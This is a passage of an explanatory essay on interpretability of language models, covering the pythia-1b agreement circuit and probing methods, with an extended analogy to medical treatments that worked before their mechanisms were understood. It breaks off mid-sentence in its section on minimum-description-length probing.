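# Interpretability of language models: probes, causal interventions and the gap between what works and what is explained

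## What a language model computes, and three kinds of claim about its insides

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. Interpretability is the study of what happens between the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out. The field exists because nobody programs the steps of that computation by hand. Developers design a training process, and the model acquires its abilities during training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities, and do not need to.

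The network starts with random parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of some text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. After trillions of rounds, the predictions are good. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener waters and weeds around without knowing how it works.

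Since 2016, researchers have trained classifiers to read properties from a model's internal numbers, altered those numbers to see what changes, and tried to reconstruct whole computations. People can easily mistake success at one of these for success at another.

### "The keys to the cabinet"

English verbs agree with their subjects, so "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this phrase in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to show why agreement is a good test of a network's grammar. The noun closest to the verb is "cabinet", which is singular but isn't the subject, so a model that went by the nearest noun would answer "is".

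In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used the same phrase as their lead example and traced agreement inside pythia-1b, an openly released model with about a billion parameters. Today's commercial models are far larger, but as far as outsiders can tell, they share its basic design, the transformer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Here there are five, one per word. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary ("The" is number 510), which the model uses to look up a row of 2,048 numbers in a table. This row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

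Sixteen layers follow. Each has eight attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both add their results to the stream:

$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

Here $r_j^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, $O$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ is that of the feed-forward block. A layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its opposite. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position.

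Information moves from one stream to another only through attention heads. At every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value (this "key" is unrelated to the word "keys" in the phrase). To update the stream at "cabinet", the head multiplies the query there with the key of each token up to and including "cabinet", which gives five scores. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the five value vectors. If "keys" gets a large weight, information about "keys" is added to the stream at "cabinet". Predicting a plural verb requires some transfer like this, because the model computes its prediction from the stream at the last position, where the word is singular.

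The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It expands the 2,048 numbers into 8,192 activation values, one per neuron, moves most negative values close to zero, and reduces the result back to 2,048 numbers.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "cabinet" with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, a raw score for that token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Under this formula, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

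$$\ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}} = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

Yao and colleagues measured this gap on 192 pairs of phrases with the same structure, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They also tested the verbs "was/were" and "has/have". The model preferred the correct verb form for both phrases in 94.8% of pairs. The average gap was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. The errors came from phrases whose second noun differed in number from the subject, as in the "cabinet" example.

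### Why the numbers alone do not explain the answer

Anyone with a copy of the model can print its billion parameters and the 655,360 neuron values that the feed-forward blocks produce for our five tokens (16 layers × 8,192 neurons × 5 positions). With enough patience, they could redo the arithmetic by hand and get the same probabilities. They would still not know which values mattered, what those values stood for, or whether the same ones would matter for guards and doctors.

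Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function. This would restate the network's behaviour in a different notation, but would not, on its own, explain why the network behaves as it does in a particular context.

The numbers are hard to interpret partly because they have no labels, and a single slot in the list need not correspond to anything. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give a toy example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, using lists of three numbers. One network encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0) and "singular" as (0, 1, 0). Another encodes them as (0.5, −3, 2) and (1.5, 7, 4), so none of its slots means "singular". With suitable weights, the two networks still produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as long as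 no nonlinear step intervenes.

In the second network, a direction can still represent "singular". A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in the space of possible activations, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a common hypothesis in the field that networks represent concepts as such directions rather than as single neurons.

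The evidence for grammatical number is good. In pythia-1b, one attention head in layer 13 carries most of the number information, and its output at each position is a list of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues found a single direction in that output that accounts for nearly all of the head's contribution to agreement. When they replaced only the value along this direction with the value from the opposite-number phrase, the model moved 71% of the way to the opposite verb preference. Replacing the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) had already reported this arrangement in one of Google's Gemma models, where one head writes the subject's number along a single direction and later neurons read it.

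### Decodable, used, explained

Someone who says that a model "represents" the number of the subject may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that number is decodable, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained for the purpose) can tell singular from plural given the activation at some position. This is easy for "keys", since its vector differs from the vector for "key" even before the first layer has run. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) decoded the number of nouns almost perfectly at every layer of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The number of "cabinet" should be decodable too, even though a model that gets agreement right must not use it to choose the verb. Millière and Buckner compare such cases to someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments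 one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it changes the verb. Lasri and colleagues tested this by erasing directions from BERT's activations. At the position of the subject, erasing the directions that carry number in nouns damaged agreement, but erasing those that carry number in verbs did not. Solinsky and Pakhomov saw something similar in Pythia-70m, a much smaller relative of pythia-1b. They studied features, which are directions that a second network picks out as candidates for single concepts. More features marked plural nouns than affected the verb.

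They also ran into the reverse problem. Setting one feature to a high value by hand pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs. But in ordinary runs on phrases like "The man that the dog sees", the feature's value depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural and ignored the number of "man". The intervention showed that the feature could influence the verb, but only the ordinary runs showed that the model does not use it to make the verb agree with "man". A claim that a model uses a feature therefore needs evidence from both interventions and ordinary runs.

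The strongest claim is that we know the mechanism, and showing that a model uses a piece of information does not establish it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found one direction for subject–verb agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Flipping the activations along that direction reversed the models' choice between singular and plural verbs, including when they wrote open-ended text. This is very clear evidence that the models use the direction, but it doesn't show which neurons responded to the plural in "keys", how the signal reached "cabinet", or what turned it into a higher logit for "are".

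Schiffman would not consider this a great loss. He argues that training selects for behaviour and leaves the internal wiring largely free, so the wiring of any one model may be an accident of its training run, and researchers should look for what all models share. The training history of pythia-1b supports his premise. After 2,000 steps the model already scored 99% on agreement. At that stage two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal, and Yao and colleagues needed roughly 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for half of the effect. By the end of training a different head, in layer 13, had replaced them, and about 31 neurons were enough. Accuracy had hardly changed, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed the difference.

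Even so, anyone who wants to know why this model, as it stands, gets a particular phrase wrong needs to know its actual wiring.

### Mechanism and practical success

"Mechanism" has a fairly settled meaning in the philosophy of science. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. In one of the paper's biological examples, a nerve cell releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, which changes the voltage of the next cell. The entities include the molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. A complete description shows how each stage produces the next, so an explanation is incomplete if nobody can name the activity that connects two stages.

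According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers have mostly avoided setting necessary and sufficient conditions for a mechanism and have tried to capture how scientists use the word. Williams and colleagues write that a complex system has no single correct division into parts. You can describe a network by its heads, its neurons or its directions, and the best choice depends on what you want to predict or change. Knowing the mechanism is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim to know it should be read at a stated level of detail.

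A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular task. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b, a fairly advanced case, has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns. The layer-13 head carries the signal to the last position, where three neurons promote the right verb form and five, oddly, work against it. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the gap between right and wrong verb fell from 3.48 to 0.76. When they copied in activations from the opposite-number phrase, a technique called activation patching, the gap became −2.29; a full reversal would have been −3.48.

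The circuit also shows how the model distinguishes singular from plural, which its answers do not reveal. The ten neurons at the subject respond about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that are not nouns, so these neurons mark only plurals, and the model assumes singular when there is no mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov reached much the same conclusion by a different method in Pythia-70m, and then in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

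The circuit still omits some steps. The first feed-forward block may construct the number signal from the word "keys", but Yao and colleagues left it out because disabling it harms the model's predictions generally. The layer-13 head picks up part of the signal at the preposition, a step the circuit also omits, and a second head carries a little more. Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cuts the circuit's control over the verb from 83% to 42%. Yao and colleagues do not call the circuit the complete mechanism, and it covers only one rule of grammar in a small model.

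Practical success means a reliable, tested effect, whether or not anyone can explain it. By this measure, pythia-1b succeeds at agreement, and flipping Schiffman's direction succeeds at inverting it. Sharkey and colleagues link understanding to practical success by defining understanding of a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms for prediction or some other practical goal. This is reasonable, since an account of a mechanism that helped nobody predict anything would be suspect. But practical success doesn't imply understanding, because a technique can work before anyone knows why.

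Doctors tested many treatments and relied on them for decades before anyone could say how they worked. They also lost one cure they already had, because they trusted a wrong explanation of how it worked.

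## Medicine before mechanisms: cures, lost cures and false explanations, 1747–1991

Citrus juice was the lost cure for scurvy. Carpenter, in *The Nobel Prize and the discovery of vitamins*, describes how the disease set in after ten to twelve weeks at sea on dry food. Sailors grew weak, their joints ached, their teeth came loose, and some died in the middle of a sentence. In the eighteenth century, scurvy killed many more Royal Navy sailors than enemy action did (Milne and Chalmers, 2004, *Documenting the evidence*). Commodore George Anson left for the South Seas in 1740 with eight ships and 1,854 men. He returned with one ship and 188 men, and scurvy had killed most of the others.

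### Twelve sailors in six pairs

On 20 May 1747, aboard HMS Salisbury, the naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve scurvy patients whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". He housed them together, fed them the same diet and split them into pairs. Each pair got a different daily treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days. Lind reported that by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, although his gums had not yet healed.

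Lind gave no reason for picking these six treatments. Ulrich Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, calls the method "controlled empiricism". Two patients per treatment is very few, but sailors with scurvy did not normally recover on ship's rations, so a recovery within six days stood out. Lind presumably had no untreated group for the same reason, as *'A Defence of Physick'*, a history of early trial proposals, suggests.

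Lind's explanation of scurvy was wrong. Hemilä (2022), in *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*, points out that the trial takes up three of the roughly 350 pages in Lind's book, which argues at length that damp air was the main cause. Bartholomew (2002), in *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)*, adds that Lind thought of scurvy as faulty digestion. John Bachstrom, a physician in Holland, had proposed in 1734 that a lack of fresh vegetables caused the disease. Lind knew this theory and rejected it for plausible reasons. Besieged towns had gone without vegetables for months, and ancient writers recorded no scurvy there. Parts of the Scottish Highlands had no greens for half the year, and scurvy was uncommon there too.

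The navy did not issue lemon juice to the whole fleet until 1795. Lind was partly to blame. To make the juice keep on long voyages, he recommended concentrating it by heating it for hours at close to boiling point. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and surgeons who tried the concentrate saw no benefit. Captain James Cook sailed for three years without losing a man to scurvy, but he used so many measures at once that nobody could tell which had worked. He favoured malt extract, which was cheap and fitted a theory popular among leading physicians that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction.

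A fleet changed minds by reaching Madras after nineteen weeks without a port call, well stocked with lemon juice and free of scurvy. The 1795 order greatly reduced scurvy. Lind had seen 1,146 scurvy patients in his first two years at Haslar, the navy's hospital near Portsmouth, but the hospital received only two in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

Nobody knew what in the juice did this until 185 years after the trial, in 1932. Even now the explanation is incomplete. In the textbook account, scurvy occurs because the body needs vitamin C to make collagen, the protein that holds tissue together. Hemilä objects that other substances, such as carnitine, prolong the lives of guinea pigs deprived of the vitamin, so defective collagen can't fully explain the disease.

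### Aspirin and ether

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. People took it for fever and pain for 72 years before the British pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops tissues from making prostaglandins, substances that promote inflammation and fever and make nerves more sensitive to pain. (The computer scientists Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, credit the discovery to a 2011 article, forty years too late.)

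General anaesthesia has gone without a full explanation for longer. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient or animal needs. This helped predict doses and suggested that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that anaesthetics also inhibit a purified protein with no membrane present, and most researchers now think the drugs act on proteins. Many anaesthetics strengthen the action of receptors that quiet nerve cells, but how this causes unconsciousness is still only partly understood. Anaesthetists work without a full explanation by controlling the dose and watching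 the patient.

### Why effects come first

To learn whether a treatment works, a doctor needs a fair way of assigning patients to it and a count of what happens to them. If $d_1$ of $n_1$ treated patients die, and $d_2$ of $n_2$ comparable patients die without the treatment, the estimated effect on mortality is

$$\frac{d_1}{n_1} - \frac{d_2}{n_2}$$

This expression includes nothing about the inside of the body. The Paris physician Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis explained the idea in 1835 in *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires*. His method was to take five hundred patients "indiscriminately" in an epidemic, treat them one way, treat five hundred others another way, and compare the deaths. He expected the differences between patients to cancel out in groups this large. That is too optimistic unless patients are assigned to treatments at random, but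 random assignment doesn't require a theory of the disease either.

People also find treatments by trying things, without formal comparison. In 1498, when Vasco da Gama's crew had scurvy off East Africa, they bought oranges from local traders and recovered within six days. Da Gama credited the good air, but his men asked for oranges the next time they fell ill.

Researchers often cannot explain why something works until they have the right experimental tool. A chemist in 1850 who separated lemon juice into twenty fractions to find the active one would have needed to test each fraction on an animal with scurvy. The usual laboratory animals would not have developed the disease, because almost all mammals make their own vitamin C. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich found that guinea pigs can get scurvy. King (1953), who had isolated the vitamin himself, wrote in *The discovery and chemistry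 of vitamin C* that progress had lacked a key until that finding.

The test did not settle the matter at once. In 1917 Elmer McCollum, one of the leading nutrition scientists in the United States, concluded from his own guinea-pig experiments that constipation caused scurvy and that orange juice worked as a laxative. In 1928 Albert Szent-Györgyi, who was studying something else, isolated an unfamiliar sugar-like substance from adrenal glands and citrus fruit and proposed calling it "Godnose". According to Carpenter, four years passed before anyone, including Szent-Györgyi, realised that it was vitamin C.

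### Right treatments, wrong reasons

Women at the Vienna General Hospital gave birth in one of two clinics, depending largely on the day they arrived. Medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. Between 1841 and 1846, 9.9% of mothers died in the first and 3.9% in the second, mostly of childbed fever. In the spring of 1847 a colleague of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed signs of disease like those in the dead mothers. Semmelweis inferred that students were carrying particles from corpses from the dissecting room to the ward. From mid-May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which he chose because it removed the smell.

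Mortality in the first clinic fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, the first full year of washing. The second clinic's rate also fell, from 2.8% to 1.3%, so washing may not explain all of the first clinic's improvement. But the gap between the clinics had disappeared, and it is hard to think of a reason other than washing.

Semmelweis's theory that childbed fever came from corpses led him to the right treatment, but its errors also led to deaths. It implied that doctors only needed to wash on their way into the ward. In October 1847, a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the doctors began their rounds, and eleven of the twelve women they examined after her died. Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients and ordered washing between examinations. He still did not know about bacteria that multiply and spread from person to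 person, which Louis Pasteur identified in childbed fever in 1879. Many doctors rejected the washing along with Semmelweis's theory.

Beriberi, a disease that causes weakness, numbness and eventually heart failure, has a similar history. In Java in the 1890s, the Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman noticed that chickens fed on white rice developed weak legs and recovered when he added back the bran that milling removes. Adolphe Vorderman, who inspected the island's prisons, then compared their records. Fewer than one prisoner in 10,000 had beriberi in prisons that served mostly brown rice, compared with one in 39 in those that served mainly white rice. Eijkman thought that starch was poisonous and that the bran contained an antidote. If so, a diet without starch should have been safe, but when his successor, Gerrit Grijns, fed chickens only meat heated under pressure, they still fell ill.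 The bran supplied something the birds needed whether or not they ate starch.

### From lemons to limes

In the 1860s the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with cheaper limes from the Caribbean, according to the BBC's *James Lind*. Limes also taste sourer, and many people believed that acid cured scurvy. BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge* notes that Lind's results were already evidence against this, since vinegar and sulphuric acid had not helped his patients. Limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons (about half, by the BBC's figure), and storing and processing the juice reduced the amount further. The weaker juice made little difference for a while, because steamships had shortened voyages so much that most crews reached fresh food before they could develop scurvy.

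Polar expeditions had no ports to call at. Scurvy broke out among the sledging parties of the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76 within weeks of their leaving the ships. An Admiralty committee blamed the commander, George Nares, for sending them out without lime juice, as a parliamentary question recorded in Hansard shows. The sledgers did lack it, but the crews had been drinking lime juice on board all winter. Men with good stores of vitamin C do not normally fall ill that quickly, so the juice on the ships was probably too weak.

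Failures like this damaged the reputation of citrus juice in general. Joseph Lister, who introduced antiseptic surgery, was among those who blamed scurvy on poisons in spoiled food. In 1911, four years after Holst and Frölich published their guinea-pig experiments, a navy surgeon on Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole lectured his companions on the disease. According to an essay on the blog Idle Words (2010), he listed darkness, cold and hard work among its important causes, and the expedition had brought a sodium salt to make the blood more alkaline if anyone fell ill.

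The Admiralty had hospital records showing that the juice worked, but it could not tell which changes to the juice would matter. Lind had made the same kind of mistake when he boiled it down. The problem recurred late in the nineteenth century, when some infants fed heated milk and artificial foods developed scurvy, which doctors called Barlow's disease. Unless you know which part of a treatment cures the disease, its success is only weak evidence that a substitute, or the same treatment prepared differently, will also work.

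Not knowing why citrus worked also made the failure hard to repair. When men issued lime juice got scurvy, the juice might have been weak, the men might have skipped their ration, or citrus might never have been the cure. With a chemical test for vitamin C, a ship's surgeon could have checked in an afternoon whether the juice was weak. Aspirin shows the benefit of having an explanation. After Vane's discovery, researchers worked out that aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so a small daily dose hinders clotting even though the drug leaves the blood within hours.

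Still, the navy could have avoided its mistake without knowing any chemistry, by comparing limes with lemons in a second trial like Lind's. Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London made this comparison in guinea pigs in 1918 and found lime juice far less effective against scurvy. Nobody had isolated vitamin C yet, and McCollum was still attributing scurvy in guinea pigs to constipation.

### Two persuasive theories and the death counts

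Physicians who bled their patients thought they could explain why it worked. Followers of Galen, the ancient Greek physician, believed that bleeding removed excess heat. In early nineteenth-century Paris, François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and doctors put leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

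Most bled patients got better, which seemed to confirm the theory. A speaker quoted in the nineteenth-century *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* pointed out that uncomplicated pneumonia rarely killed people with any treatment or none, so their recovery was no evidence that bleeding had helped.

Louis went through his records of 77 pneumonia patients who had been healthy before they fell ill. He compared those first bled in the first four days with those bled later:

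| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Days 1–4 | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| Days 5–9 | 36 | 9 | 25% |

Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd". If bleeding cured pneumonia, prompt bleeding should have saved more people. But the figures are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. All 77 patients were bled, so the figures compare early with late bleeding and cannot show what happens without any. There were nearly twice as many patients over fifty among those bled on the first day as among those bled later. In a modern reanalysis, the difference in deaths falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). Louis noted that the illness was about three days shorter in patients bled early, and he went on recommending bleeding for severe cases.

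Later doctors did report on patients they had not bled. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, pooled hospital figures from about 1820 to 1863 and found that 19.9% of bled patients died, against 12.8% of the others. These weren't controlled comparisons either, because most of the unbled patients came later, when other things had also changed. At the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary, the death rate was 34.3% in the earlier, bled group and 2.6% in the later one. In Stockholm, where one physician reported on more than a thousand patients in each period, the rate fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the hospital figures suggests that bleeding saved lives.

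One can still construct a plausible theory in favour of bloodletting. Brabin estimates that taking two litres of blood removes about a quarter of a man's iron, which bacteria need to grow. That might explain why survivors had shorter illnesses, but it gives no reason to discount the deaths.

Louis's figures probably did not end bloodletting. Broussais's theory was already losing support when Louis's book came out. In Sweden, according to *The Open Body Closed*, doctors gave up bloodletting from the middle of the century without openly weighing its merits, and came to regard it as something that quacks and peasants did.

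A much better theory failed in the 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart's rhythm breaks down. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so many cardiologists concluded that the drugs would prevent deaths and prescribed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by random assignment. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and admitted only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then gave 755 patients one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and published the full results in 1991.

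The likely reason is that these drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slower signal can circle back and set off the fatal rhythm the drugs were supposed to prevent. The cardiologists were right that the drugs reduced extra beats, but they had assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

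## 2016–2020: reading internal states with probes

In the late 2010s, researchers studied the internal states of language models with small classifiers called probes. They relied on the probes' accuracy, which was easy to measure, but it took them several years of argument to work out what a high accuracy meant.

### How to train a probe

Suppose you want to know whether the activations in a model's sixth layer distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. You freeze the model, so that nothing you do later changes its parameters. You run it on a few thousand sentences whose nouns someone has labelled, and for each noun you save the layer-six activation $h$ together with the label. Then you fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the noun is plural as

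$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means adjusting both to minimise the average of $-\log p$ for the correct labels. You then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences and repeat for the other layers. If the property has more than two values, as part of speech does, the probe has one direction per value and picks the value with the highest score.

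Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked with image classifiers. In one of these, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first of 16 blocks and to 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next.

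A network's layers cannot add information about a photograph that the photograph did not contain, but they can rearrange that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes may contain more information than the picture on a screen, but only the picture would help you run away in time.

They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

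### The order of BERT's layers

Older language software worked in stages. One program labelled parts of speech, another worked out the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same order in the 24 layers of BERT-large.

They used eight labelling tasks. For each one, they trained a probe on the word vectors that enter the network, then another on the word vectors plus layer 1, then another with layer 2 as well, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, then the average depth at which the probe begins to label examples correctly is roughly

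$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

As a second measure, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and checked which layers got the most weight. On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

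The two measures give the same order but different depths. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Most part-of-speech cases are easy, since word vectors alone gave the right answer for 89% of them. *What do you learn from context?* (2019), which introduced this style of probing, found that context helped less with meaning than with grammar. On semantic tasks, models like BERT improved only slightly over word vectors without context.

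Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place, while probes that also had later layers labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The label changed after the probes had identified Toronto as what was "smoked". Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model revising an earlier decision in light of the semantic role. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show that identifying the role caused the label to change.

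### Grammar as distance

Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree, with a line from each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". A single line joins "chef" to "was", while "store" is four lines away from "was" even though it comes right before it in the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations encode the whole tree in this form. Their probe defines a squared distance between the activations of words $i$ and $j$:

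$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top} \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The matrix $B$ is the only thing they train. It stretches some directions in activation space, shrinks others, and can discard those that have nothing to do with grammar. Training adjusts $B$ so that these squared distances match the number of lines $d_T$ between words in hand-drawn trees. For each sentence $s$ it minimises

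$$\frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

summed over the training sentences, where $|s|$ is the number of words. For a new sentence, the researchers compute the distance between every pair of words and join the words into a tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of the true tree's lines that this tree reproduces, ignoring their direction.

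They applied the probe to BERT and to ELMo, a slightly older model that processes a sentence one word at a time in both directions.

| What the tree comes from | Lines recovered |
|---|---:|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Averages of word vectors, with nearby words counting more | 51.7% |
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8% |
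| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Simply linking neighbouring words scores 48.9%, which makes BERT's 82.5% less impressive. Still, ELMo's first layer scores 17 points higher than the untrained layer, and the two have the same capacity, so the difference comes from training. The trees also occupied few dimensions, since letting $B$ keep more than 64 or 128, out of as many as 1,024, brought no further gain.

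Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep neural network would recover more of each tree. They chose a weaker probe because it tests a definite claim about the geometry of the activations, whereas a deep network might simply learn to parse. Distances omit the direction and type of each link. A second probe, for depth in the tree, helps to recover the direction, but distances cannot represent the type, according to *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). It is also uncertain whether the probe finds abstract grammar. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it remained unclear whether such probes rely partly on cruder cues.

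### Random labels

A probe that labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy might be reading them from the activations, or it might have learned to label words by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the second possibility. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and attached it to all occurrences of that word. "Walk" might become an adverb everywhere. No model has learned these labels from text, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its label. They called this a control task and defined

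$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Here is an invented example of why it matters. You test two probes on 100 words, each a noun or a verb in its sentence. Ninety of them, like "table", have the same label throughout your data. The other ten, like "walk", have labels that depend on the sentence.

The first probe is a large neural network that identifies each word and returns that word's most common label in training. It gets all of the first ninety right and six of the other ten, for an accuracy of 96%. The second is a linear probe that uses a direction that represents the word's role in its sentence. It gets 85 of the ninety right and nine of the ten, for 94%. On the control task, the first probe scores 100%, since it saw all the words in training, and the second scores 58%, not far above chance. Their selectivities are −4 and 36 points.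 The first probe is more accurate, but a lookup table of each word's most common label would match its accuracy without using a language model.

Real probes differed in the same way, though less sharply. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on control labels. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. With only ten hidden units, it scored 97.2% and 80.6%, so most of the 1,000 units were unnecessary for predicting the real labels. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, did not help.

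Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better for parts of speech than its second, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the original words, so the probe may have scored better there because it could identify those words more easily. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of a probe as a craftsperson rather than a thermometer, because its accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on the representation it is given.

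A model may encode a property even when a probe for it has low selectivity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity throughout the training of two models. For the length of grammatical links and the depth of words in the syntax tree, selectivity was negative at every stage, because identifying a word is easier than working out its place in a sentence. It still rose steadily during training.

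### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without using the activations, she needs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.

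She can do better if both of them train the same probe as they go. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels in full. She and Bob each train a probe on those, and she uses its predictions to compress the next portion, since a label that the probe expects takes few bits to confirm. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the first portion has $m$ labels out of $n$, the total length is

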